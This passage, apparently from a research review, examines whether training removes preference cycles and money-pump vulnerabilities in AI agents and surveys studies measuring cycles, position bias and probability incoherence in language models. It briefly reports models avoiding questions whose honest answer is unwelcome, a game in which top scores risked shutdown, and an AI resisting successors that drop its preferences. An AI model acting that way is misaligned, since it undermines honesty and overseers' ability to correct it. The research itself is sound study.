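A developer can meet the second and third conditions by including trades in training and penalising the agent for its losses. How often ordinary training meets them is an empirical question. The fourth condition is harder to arrange because it depends on how the network generalises. If the argument from varied competence is right, it would help here.

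Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, point out that several different rules of animal behaviour may do well in the environment where they evolved, but some of them may do very badly somewhere new, such as a laboratory. Natural selection cannot favour one rule over another while they all work equally well, and a training signal has the same limitation.

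### How strong the pressure is

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any real system. An agent that holds A may receive three offers in a row: C for A, B for C, and A for B. It accepts them with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. Each probability depends on its own adjustable number θ through the sigmoid function, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which turns any number into a probability. A dealer makes the full set of offers in a fraction *q* of training attempts, and an agent that accepts all three loses *c*. An incomplete round costs nothing. The agent's average loss per attempt is then

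*L* = *q* · *c* · *p*₁ · *p*₂ · *p*₃.

The slope of the sigmoid is *p*(1 − *p*), so the pressure on the first trade, meaning the rate at which the loss falls as training lowers θ₁, is

∂*L*/∂θ₁ = *q* · *c* · *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂ · *p*₃.

If the agent accepts each trade 90% of the time, the dealer appears in one attempt in a thousand, and a full round costs 1 unit, this comes to 0.001 × 0.09 × 0.81, or about 0.00007.

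If nothing opposed it, even this small pressure would eventually break the cycle. But accepting C for A may be useful at other times. Suppose accepting it earns the agent an extra reward averaging *b* per attempt. This pushes θ₁ up at a rate of *b* · *p*₁(1 − *p*₁). The downward pressure from the loss has the same factor *p*₁(1 − *p*₁), so the reward outweighs the loss once *b* exceeds *q* · *c* · *p*₂ · *p*₃, which is about 0.0008. If the agent is offered this trade by itself in one attempt in ten, a gain of less than a hundredth of a unit each time is enough to keep the agent accepting it.

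That reward reinforces only the first trade, and training could still break the cycle at the second or third. The whole cycle persists only if training rewards each trade at least somewhat, which could easily happen if training generally rewards an agent for accepting reasonable-looking offers.

The training pressure against accepting these trades also weakens as the agent accepts them more consistently. If the agent accepts each trade 99% of the time instead of 90%, its average loss rises by about a third, but the pressure on each trade falls to less than a seventh. An agent that almost never refuses has few attempts in which refusing turned out better, so training has little to reinforce.

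The loss stops as soon as the agent reliably refuses any one of the trades. Each refusal gives a different consistent ranking:

| Trade the agent learns to refuse | Its ranking afterwards, best first |
|---|---|
| C for A | A, B, C |
| B for C | C, A, B |
| A for B | B, C, A |

All three rankings bring the loss to zero, so the training signal doesn't favour any of them. The pressure on each trade is *L*(1 − *p*), so it is strongest on the trade the agent was already least likely to accept. If the agent starts out accepting the first trade 80% of the time and the others 90% of the time, the pressure on the first is twice as strong as on each of the others. Small chance differences in the starting probabilities may therefore decide which laptop the agent ends up liking best, and knowing that training removed the cycle isn't enough to tell which one it is.

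### Who would do the pumping

The philosopher Adam Bales examines the selection argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), as it applies to AI systems roughly as capable as humans across science, business and politics. According to the argument, developers will work hard to make these systems competent, will keep and improve the most capable ones, and will use AI to help. This effort should remove exploitable preferences along the way. Bales thinks the argument has some force, but he doubts that it shows such systems will be completely unexploitable, because complete unexploitability would bring smaller benefits and greater drawbacks than people assume.

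An agent benefits from being immune to exploitation only if someone knows its preferences, wants to take advantage of them and has the means to do it. For example, if an agent has cyclic preferences that involve a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can make money from them.

These requirements protect an AI agent less than they would protect a person. Many customers may use copies of the same model, so a dishonest dealer could buy access to it, run thousands of practice negotiations in private and then use the successful tactics against every customer's copy. Bales mentions that an adversary might also get hold of an AI's source code, which could make some kinds of exploitation more likely. The dealer makes the losses more realistic, so the first condition becomes easier to meet. But he arrives after training, which therefore has no chance to correct the losses, so the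 second condition is no easier to meet.

An agent can lose money even when nobody is trying to take it, like Omohundro's driver, who goes round in circles. Bales accepts this, but points out that it gives a reason to remove only the inconsistencies that ordinary events are likely to trigger. There would be a reason to remove them all only if adversaries could search for any weakness.

Those adversaries have other methods. A fraudster can lie, an employer with economic power can impose bad terms, and an investor can profit from one who understands the market less well. An agent whose preferences satisfy every axiom is still vulnerable to all these methods. A developer who wants an agent to stop losing money might therefore do better by training it to recognise false invoices, or to reason well about financial markets, than by making its preferences consistent. Bales counts this as an opportunity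 cost of consistency, though he notes that it might disappear if developers had enough resources to do everything.

He also gives an example of successful organizations that remain exploitable. Suppose a company board has three members, Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member can have a consistent ranking, but by majority vote the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which is a cycle. Companies face strong commercial pressure to make good decisions, and many of their boards still decide by majority vote. Either the cycles do little harm or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

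Bales doesn't regard this as decisive. The example shows that an organisation can do well without consistent preferences, but nobody in it loses money. A board usually controls its own agenda and keeps minutes, and it can decline to reopen a settled question. These habits would protect it from most money pumps, even though its members' votes would still form a cycle.

### Avoiding the dealer instead of the cycle

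An AI agent could protect itself in the same way, by limiting the number of swaps it makes with one dealer, checking each offer against its records, or asking a person before it pays a third fee. Any of these might be a cheap and adequate solution for its owner.

The model can include an agent that recognises the dealer's round trip and refuses to take part with probability *r*, which depends on an adjustable number of its own through the same sigmoid function. The average loss becomes *q* · *c* · (1 − *r*) · *p*₁ · *p*₂ · *p*₃, and the push towards recognising round trips is *r*/(1 − *p*₁) times the push against the first trade. With *p*₁ at 90%, it is five times as strong if the agent starts out recognising half of all round trips, but only a tenth as strong if it recognises one in a hundred. Training therefore mostly strengthens the defence that the agent already has to some degree.

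Recognising round trips also lets the agent in this model keep the reward *b* that it gets from trading C for A at other times. It would lose that reward if it learned to refuse the trade altogether. So when the individual trades are useful, training may well leave the cyclic preferences in place and produce an agent that is good at spotting when a dealer is leading it in a circle. This would be an improvement for the owner, but a dealer could defeat it by disguising the offers or spreading them over several sessions.

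Full consistency also takes a lot of computation. Bales cites work arguing that no realistic machine could calculate expected utilities over finely described situations, because the amount of computation grows too fast. The same problem applies to an agent that only behaves as if it had done the calculation, since something must have produced the right choices. He thinks this is a stronger argument against perfect consistency than against a good approximation. An agent could approximate it by describing the world more coarsely, or by getting its choices right only in the situations it is most likely to meet.

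More capable agents may find consistency harder in one respect. An agent that compares laptops only by price has little opportunity to form a preference cycle, but one that also weighs battery life, repair records and each employee's habits has many more comparisons to keep consistent. Bales mentions observations that many non-human animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, and suggests that people's finer distinctions may be part of the reason. A more capable agent might also be better at checking its own choices, so this consideration alone doesn't show whether greater capability makes agents more or less consistent.

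### What an agent would give up

To get rid of a strict cycle, an agent has to lose at least one of the preferences in it. Bales describes an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. A successor with consistent preferences must lack at least one of these. Suppose the successor prefers A to C, and so is willing to pay to get A instead of C. The first AI prefers C to A, so if it cares which outcome occurs no matter who brings it about, it will regard this as paying to make things worse. Grace similarly leaves open whether an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform.

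The objection applies to an AI that rewrites itself or designs its successors, which was Omohundro's original case. It has much less force against ordinary training, because gradient descent changes the weights whether or not the agent would approve. Even an AI that can choose would weigh the change against how much it loses through the cycle. If a dealer takes 3 units from it every day, it may gladly give up its weakest preference to stop the losses, but it has little reason to if it expects to meet such a dealer once in a thousand years. It could also keep all three preferences and stop trading, which would sacrifice less than giving up a preference or continuing to lose units.

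Bales defends a weaker claim. He expects the development of advanced AI to push systems towards being harder to exploit, especially in situations they are likely to meet and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk. This is compatible with Grace's position, and neither estimates how strong the push is. Grace observes that people still choose inconsistently between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. But she warns against reading too much into this, since computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans just as long.

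### Foragers that choose in a circle

Selection for success can sometimes produce a cycle, although the argument so far has assumed that a cycle is at best harmless. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) models an animal that has to get through the winter without starving or meeting a predator. It shows that the strategy most likely to succeed can involve intransitive choices. An option that the animal doesn't take now may still be there later, which insures the animal against a run of bad luck.

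In a simpler example, invented here to show the mechanism, an animal has access to two of three feeding sites, and both remain available on the second day. The animal must eat within two days, and once it has eaten it can stay safely in its burrow. Site A has no predators, but the animal finds food there on only 20% of days. At site B it finds food on half of all days and has a 20% chance of being killed. At site C it always finds food but has a 25% chance of being killed.

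| Sites available | Chance of survival with each first choice | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | A: 80%, C: 75% | A |
| B and C | B: 70%, C: 75% | C |
| A and B | A: 52%, B: 56% | B |

When the alternative is C, the animal can try the safe site, A, first, because it will still have a good chance at C tomorrow if it finds nothing. When the only alternative is B, the fallback is much worse, so it should go to B straight away. It therefore chooses A over C, C over B, and B over A, although it has a single aim throughout.

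A trader could not easily make money from this cycle, because it exists only while the rejected site stays available, and the trader's swaps would take that site away. Suppose he gave the animal access to only one site for both days and offered to swap it for another. The animal's chance of survival would be 75% with C, 56% with B and 36% with A, so it would rank the sites in that order, with no cycle.

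The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* describes a more general result that McNamara, Houston and their colleague Peter Trimmer published later. In their model, a forager that tries to gain energy as fast as possible over the long run can make circular choices even if its condition never changes. The result requires only that the options available now indicate what will be available soon, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle than the others. By the same reasoning, when a small property developer renovates one house at a time, the presence of a third house can change which of the other two is the better purchase.

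Training by reward could produce such patterns in AI agents for the same reason. If an agent has learned that suppliers who are in stock today will probably be in stock tomorrow, its best choice between two of them may depend on which one it can use as a backup. An experimenter who recorded only the agent's choices would see a cycle, and training that removed the cycle would lower the agent's score.

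### Markets and mistaken traders

Economists make a similar selection argument, called the market selection hypothesis, that traders with inaccurate beliefs lose money to traders with accurate ones and are eventually driven out of the market. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, worked out when this is true.

Which traders survive in the long run depends on whether the market is complete, which roughly means that traders can buy and sell claims on every circumstance that might affect them. In a complete market, a trader's survival depends only on her beliefs and how much weight she gives the future. If traders are alike in other respects, the market favours those who initially gave the truth some chance and who update their beliefs by the rules of probability. In an incomplete market, these conclusions can fail, and survival may also depend on how traders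 value what they consume.

The result concerns beliefs, not cyclic preferences, so it can't show directly whether training removes exploitable preferences. But it shows how much selection depends on the available bets. Someone who badly misjudges the chance of a flood may never lose money through that mistake if nobody sells flood insurance or anything else whose price depends on floods. A training run is more like such an incomplete market, because it includes only the trades that developers put into it or that happen to come up in its tasks.

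## Preference cycles measured in models of rising capability

If training removes costly inconsistencies, more capable models should show fewer of them. Researchers can test this by asking many models the same questions and comparing their answers. The usual measure is cycle probability, the share of sampled triples in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

If a model chose between each pair of options by coin toss, about a quarter of triples would be cyclic, which is close to the maximum for any large set of options. A cycle probability of zero would rule out longer cycles too, as long as the model preferred one option in every pair.

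### Fewer cycles in larger models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid hitting the Earth. They asked 23 chat models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, because the answers vary. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so an algorithm chose which to ask about, focusing on pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value.

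They then fitted a random utility model to the answers. This kind of model gives each option one underlying score and treats inconsistent choices as noise around it. In their version, the utility of outcome *x* varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μₓ and variance σₓ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

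where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses *x* 84% of the time.

The probability of a preference cycle fell steeply as models scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and was below 1% in the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately. When Mazeika and colleagues added gambles to the list, a gamble's utility was closer to the average utility of its possible results in more capable models. This suggests that more capable models come closer to satisfying the independence axiom as well as transitivity.

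The strongest models in the study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so newer models may do better still. Larger models chose more decisively, which the paper treats as a sign that their preferences are becoming complete. But the models had to answer "A" or "B", so their preferences would look complete even if they could not rank some pairs of options. To find such a gap, a researcher would have to improve one option slightly and see whether that settles the choice.

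### What pooling over order hides

Many language models have a position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears in the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues dealt with this by asking about each pair of outcomes in both orders and adding up the answers. If a model always chooses whichever outcome comes first, each outcome gets half of the choices, and they count the model as indifferent between the two.

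The researchers argue that when a model has to pick one of two options and always answers "A", whichever option is listed first, it is expressing indifference. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o chose whichever came first. When they raised the money to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. Pooling the answers from both orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices that the researchers had held back.

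A fixed bonus for the first option would explain this evidence equally well. It would decide close comparisons without changing lopsided ones, so it would produce the same answers about the car. Pooling would still improve the predictions, because it would cancel the bonus.

Which explanation is right hardly matters to a dealer. The paper doesn't report whether GPT-4o also chose the first option when the money was $2,500 or $3,500, but suppose it did. A dealer could offer a car owner's agent $2,500 for the car, listing the money first, and then offer the car back for $3,500, listing the car first. If the agent made the same choices in real trades, it would lose $1,000 each time round, although the pooled answers would show only indifference at both prices. Pooling is a reasonable way to estimate what a model values, but it hides a weakness that someone who writes the offers could exploit.

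### Choices that models have to carry out

The models in that study faced no consequences of their answers. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead had each model name the task it preferred and then start doing it. They tested 20 models from ten providers, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

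In one experiment the models chose which of two questions to answer. The questions covered ten categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice, and most came from Quora. Each model made 900 choices, which contain 2,400 triples that can be checked for cycles. In another experiment the models chose between professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy. The researchers cut those answers off after 300 tokens to save money, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

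On questions, more capable models had fewer preference cycles. The correlation between capability and the logarithm of cycle probability was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line decline. Six other measures of capability gave correlations from −0.64 to −0.82 on questions and weaker ones, from −0.41 to −0.63, on professional tasks.

Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the models' raw choices, without correcting for position bias. They randomised the order of the two options for each choice, so a model that always picked the first option would in effect choose at random and produce cycles in about a quarter of triples. Some of the biases were very large. Between two professional tasks that it liked equally, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the one listed first by odds of about 257 to 1.

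They therefore repeated the analysis without the models whose bias was strong enough to decide at least 76% of choices between equally liked options. The table also gives the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models and so depends less on a few extreme ones. The *p*-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if capability and cycles were unrelated.

| Choices | Models included | Correlation | Rank correlation |
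|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | All 20 | −0.67 (*p* < 0.01) | −0.65 (*p* < 0.01) |
| Questions | 14 without strong position bias | −0.60 (*p* = 0.02) | −0.43 (*p* = 0.13) |
| Professional tasks | 13 without strong position bias | −0.25 (*p* = 0.42) | −0.22 (*p* = 0.48) |

For questions, the trend probably remains after filtering, though the rank correlation is no longer strong enough to rule out chance. For professional tasks, most of the trend seems to come from weaker models that responded to position. The filter hardly changes the range of capability, but it leaves only 13 or 14 models, so even a real trend would be hard to detect.

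Wang and colleagues regard the unfiltered results as more representative because they consider a model with cyclic choices incoherent whatever the cause. This seems right for exploitation, since a dealer who controls the order of the options can take advantage of position bias directly. But the cause matters for the claim about training, because a model that has stopped favouring the first option may just be reading both options more carefully, and its preferences between them may not have changed.

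Models that reasoned before answering had much smaller position biases than models that answered immediately. On professional tasks, their average bias was about a quarter as large. The two groups also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference.

Cycles can also disappear because a model becomes more decisive. Suppose a model consistently ranks A above B and B above C, but noise affects each choice independently, so it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, a common random utility model in which the odds multiply along a chain, the model chooses A over C about 84% of the time. If it chooses once between each pair, its choices form a cycle 15% of the time. If the two 70% figures rise to 90%, the cycle rate falls to 2%, although the ranking does not change.

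Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had stronger preferences, so greater decisiveness probably explains part of the decline in cycles. To separate this effect from a real change in the ranking, researchers would need to ask about each pair of options many times and check which cycles persist.

### One noisy ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked models to compare each pair of items repeatedly, using four wordings, both orders and randomly chosen labels. They tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on every pair within four sets of 50 items. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

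The test relies on a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at a rate no lower than the higher of those two rates. For example, a model that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, it falls short by 20 percentage points.

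A single ranking with the same kind of noise on every option always meets this condition. The choice probability depends only on the gap between the two options' scores, and the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so it is at least as large as either. But the condition can fail without a cycle, as in the example, where the model still chooses A over B, B over C, and A over C more than half the time.

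Random variation will produce some shortfalls even when the condition holds, so Chawla and colleagues estimated how large these would be. They ranked the items by how often each won, fitted the best curve in which the chance of winning never falls as the difference in win rates grows, and used it to simulate 1,000 sets of answers. The real shortfalls were larger than expected from the simulations. This held when the researchers analyzed one wording and one order at a time, so the shortfalls can't come only from pooling different prompts.

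Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise can explain the choices. This doesn't quite refute the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because their model lets the noise differ between options. Suppose A has a mean utility of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 3, B always has a utility of 1, and C has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The agent chooses A over B 51% of the time and B over C 98% of the time, but A over C only 64% of the time. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity even though the mean utilities rank the options A, B, C.

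A cycle in the majority choices would be harder to explain away, because under either model the option with the higher mean wins more often. Chawla and colleagues give an example from GPT-OSS 20B. It would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but it strongly favours sacrificing the old woman before the athlete. Their main test measures shortfalls, so it doesn't show how common such cycles are.

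The study includes two pairs of models from the same developers, which allow a rough comparison between older, smaller models and newer, larger ones. Each figure is the median, across combinations of wording and order, of the average shortfall beyond what the simulations predict, in percentage points.

| Model | Jokes | Moral dilemmas | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.8 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
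| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.7 | 8.6 | 0.02 |

The newer model is more consistent in five of the six comparisons, which agrees with the trend in the larger studies. The exception is Qwen on moral dilemmas, where the newer model is about twice as inconsistent as its predecessor about whom to sacrifice. The same model is almost perfectly consistent about city populations, where there is a right answer to learn. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason not to treat consistency about facts as evidence of consistency about values.

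Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several internally consistent rankings and uses one of them for each answer. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often: A, B, C; then B, C, A; then C, A, B. Two-thirds of the time it will choose A over B, and it will choose B over C and C over A just as often. Majority votes on a board of three members can form the same kind of cycle, even if each member's preferences are consistent. In most cases, a mixture of rankings predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

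The mixture can't be the whole explanation, because the method found only one ranking for Gemma 3 12B on jokes, city populations and half-lives, yet the model's choices still violated strong stochastic transitivity on all three. Some of the extra rankings on the factual tasks are also better described as mistakes, and an agent that lost money through them would need better information. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

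If the mixture account is right, a dealer's success depends on how long the agent keeps the same ranking. An agent that switched rankings randomly with each answer would accept each swap in the circle two-thirds of the time, so a dealer who repeated each offer until the agent agreed would need four or five offers to complete the circle. An agent that used one ranking for the whole conversation would refuse at least one of the swaps every time. Chawla and colleagues put each comparison to the model separately, so their data can't distinguish these cases.

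### Prices that depend on the question

A shopping agent may rank two flights consistently and still price them inconsistently. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences and asked for prices in two ways. They asked how much the person would pay for one item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another offer.

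The two kinds of answer should be consistent. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $400 for flight X and $460 for flight Y, and the fares are $300 and $330. X would leave her $100 better off and Y $130, so Y's fare could rise by $30 before she became indifferent between them. If the model's direct estimate of that increase is $10, the two answers differ by $20.

Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers, so random variation alone is unlikely to explain their results. They then found the set of values that best fitted all the averages. The remaining error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments, depending on the model, and between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels. However, the hotel questions had a different structure, so the categories aren't strictly comparable.

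In 42% to 88% of the direct comparisons, depending on the model, the two methods gave price differences that disagreed by more than random variation would explain. Most of these disagreements affected only the size of the difference, but in 2% to 12.5% of comparisons the preferred offer clearly reversed between methods. Claude Opus 4.8 had the most reversals, six out of 48, while GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 27B had one each. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but the results give no sign that the most capable models are free of the problem.

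A seller who knew about such a reversal could ask the agent to compare X and Y when he wanted it to move from X to Y, and to value each separately when he wanted it to move back. If the agent acted on each answer and paid a fee each time, the seller would have a money pump. Ford and colleagues didn't test any trades, and their models judged what somebody else would pay. The study also had no human answers for comparison, and people's stated prices are known to depend on how a question is framed.

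Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar contrast between content and presentation when they asked twelve models to choose between investments, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models' preferences were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive, and the models reliably rejected an investment with a lower return and higher risk than the alternative. But changing an investment's place in the list could change how much a model favoured it, and adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the first two could change how strongly the model preferred one of those two to the other.

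According to Buchanan and Foster, this instability changes actual choices only when two investments are close in value. Transitivity is also easy to satisfy in their test, because each investment has only two attributes.

It can be proved that a language model's choice from a single prompt always fits a random utility model. A language model gives each possible next token a score *u*, and the odds of answering "A" rather than "B" are e^((*u*_A − *u*_B)/τ), where τ is a setting called temperature that controls how random the output is. Economists use the same formula for a person whose preferences include a particular kind of random noise. If "A" scores 1 higher than "B", the model chooses "A" over "B" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5.

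This does not contradict Chawla and colleagues, because the scores belong to the answers "A" and "B" in one particular prompt. The mathematics allows the model to give an apartment a different score when it appears second or when the alternative is different. The experiments have to test whether the scores stay the same across prompts. The formula also implies that lowering the temperature makes a model's choices more decisive, which may reduce its measured cycle rate without any further training.

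### Whether measured preferences steer action

A trader can profit from an agent's preferences only if those preferences affect what the agent does. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether they do by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, though they named something else in a substantial minority of cases. This is evidence that the utilities predict more than answers of "A" or "B".

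Wang and colleagues also let models write about anything they liked, then had a language model invent questions that would lead to similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these questions to every category of real ones, so what models write freely partly predicts which of two options they choose. The comparison is imperfect because a language model wrote the favoured questions and people wrote the others, although the researchers instructed that model to imitate the casual style of real users.

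In both experiments, a choice affects only the model's next response. A stronger test is whether a model will give something up or work harder to get what it prefers. In a 2025 study by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, a model played a game for points, but earning the maximum carried a penalty, such as being shut down. In 2026, Zhou and Ackerman used models' preferred outcomes as rewards for better work and, according to Wang and colleagues, found no reliable effect.

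A model that doesn't work harder for an outcome it says it prefers may not pay for it either, and its cycles would then be inconsistent answers without a loss. But an agent that makes purchases can lose money without any deeper motivation if it accepts offers in the same pattern as it answers questions. None of these experiments had a model pay a fee to exchange one thing for another.

### Why the trend doesn't identify the cause

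More capable models differ from less capable ones in size, training data, training methods and release date. In the question experiment, cycle probability correlated about as strongly with a model's release date (−0.69) as with its capability (−0.67), so any of the differences between older and newer models could explain why cycles become rarer. Several of the 20 models also come from the same developers, so they aren't 20 independent pieces of evidence.

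The outcomes being compared are a reason to doubt that training removed the cycles because they hurt performance. Hardly any training task could give a model a lower score for preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a cloud storage account, and the storage account to the kayak. Training could still have removed such cycles indirectly, if practice on many long tasks produces a general habit of consistency that extends to choices like these. The trend is compatible with this, but it is equally compatible with explanations in which training never penalized inconsistency.

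One alternative explanation is that larger models predict text better and have absorbed a more definite picture of what people value. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more similar as capability rises, and they suspect this is because developers train on much of the same text. Pressure to avoid losses isn't enough to explain the similarity, because removing a cycle can leave any of three rankings. It could produce similar rankings if the models all started with similar tendencies, but the obvious explanation for those tendencies is shared training text.

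Models can also have consistent preferences that their developers had little reason to want. Wang and colleagues found that models consistently prefer short versions of tedious tasks and avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The preference for shorter tedious tasks seems to work against a developer who sells automation of dull work. So greater consistency and better performance on what the developer rewards may be partly separate effects of training.

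A better test would follow one model through training and measure its preference cycles before and after each stage. If cycles became rarer during next-token prediction, losses in trades could not be the reason, because the model makes no trades at that stage. If they became rarer only during reinforcement learning on long tasks, the selection argument would look much stronger. Wang and colleagues had no access to models from before the later stages of training, and Mazeika and colleagues tested only finished chat models.

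### Searching for the cycles that remain

A cycle probability below 1% describes a triple of outcomes chosen at random, but a dealer can choose the triple and needs only one cycle that he can trade in. Five hundred outcomes form about 20.7 million triples. If 1% of them were cyclic, there would be about 207,000 cycles. Even at a rate of one in a million, there would be about 20.

Finding a candidate cycle can be cheap. If one triple in 200 is cyclic, a dealer who tests triples at random will find a cycle after 200 triples, or 600 pairs, on average. Asking about each pair ten times in each order would take 12,000 questions. Wang and colleagues spent about $800 on model calls for a study that included at least 50,000 forced choices, many with a full answer as well. At that average cost, 12,000 questions would come to less than $200. The dealer could probably find a cycle with fewer questions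 by concentrating on options of similar value, where cycles are more likely. Mazeika and colleagues' algorithm does this for a different purpose.

Someone trying to profit from an agent's preference cycles would have to repeat the questions to eliminate cycles that are only noise. He would also need options that he can supply, which excludes asteroids and falls in global poverty. The agent would then have to pay for each swap, and if its cycles occur mainly among options it values almost equally, it may refuse any fee large enough to be worth collecting. Cycle probability counts a cycle among nearly equal options the same as one in which each step is worth $100, so it doesn't measure how much money the agent's owner could lose.

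The studies that report the most consistent choices average over the order of the options or keep the form of the question fixed. In a negotiation, a dealer determined to exploit the agent would choose the order and the form himself, and could change them from one offer to the next. He might use those changes instead of looking for cycles in the agent's pooled preferences.

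## Inconsistent probabilities, actions and repeated runs

An agent whose preferences contain no cycles can still be open to a Dutch book if its stated probabilities are inconsistent. Studies of preference cycles can't detect this inconsistency because they record only which option a model chooses. Other researchers have measured it directly, and have also tested whether models act on the probabilities they state and how much the results vary when a model repeats a task.

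### The profit a bettor can guarantee

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that models' probability judgments often broke the rules of probability, with systematic errors like those people make. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured such violations by calculating how much a bettor could be sure of winning if a model had to accept bets at its stated probabilities.

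Let *p*ᵢ be the model's probability for event *i*, and *b*ᵢ the bettor's stake on that event, which is negative if he bets against it. The bet costs him *b*ᵢ*p*ᵢ and pays *b*ᵢ if the event happens. Let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j*, and 0 if it doesn't. The arbitrage profit is then

max over *b* of [ min over *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1.

The inner part gives the bettor's worst outcome for any set of bets, and the outer part selects the bets that make this worst outcome as good as possible. The condition at the end limits his total stakes to one unit, since otherwise he could multiply his profit by betting more. If the result is zero, the model's probabilities are coherent, meaning that some probability distribution fits them all.

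In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the adjacent range, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two add up to 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each range for a total of about 0.2611, and sell a third of a ticket on the two ranges combined for about 0.2722. If the return falls in either range, he receives a third of a unit and owes a third of a unit. If it falls in neither, he receives and owes nothing. Either way, he keeps the difference of about 0.011.

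The same figure also measures how far the probabilities are from being consistent. Raising each of the two parts by 0.011 and lowering the whole by 0.011 would make them consistent, and changing each by less than that would not be enough. In general, the arbitrage profit is the smallest limit on the change to any one probability that still allows all of them to be made consistent.

Andrews and Sarkar used 100 stock-date pairs from August to December 2025. They gave each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, without naming the company, and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. They asked the questions in separate sessions, as would happen if different users had asked them.

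Across the 15 models tested, the average arbitrage profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, about 100 times as much. Accuracy varied much less. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), ranged from 0.197 to 0.216.

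The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.91, so the models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. This seems to support the claim that competence brings consistency, but some of the models may have been trained on news from the test period, and a model that had memorized how a stock moved would be both accurate and coherent. Also, GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, was more coherent than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer and generally more capable. Andrews and Sarkar had chosen it as their main model because early trials on other data suggested that it was unusually coherent. Even so, its result shows that models can become much more capable in other respects without matching its coherence.

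Part of the correlation also follows from arithmetic. Correcting an incoherent set of probabilities in the right way lowers its total squared error whatever happens. In the example with the three ranges, the correction lowers the Brier score by about 0.0001 per question. An average profit as large as Mistral's implies a possible improvement of at least 0.003 per question. The improvement in accuracy is roughly proportional to the square of the incoherence, while the bettor's profit is proportional to the incoherence. So a training signal that rewarded accurate forecasts would discourage large incoherence, but would have very little left to correct once the guaranteed profit had fallen to a cent per dollar.

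### More questions and stray remarks

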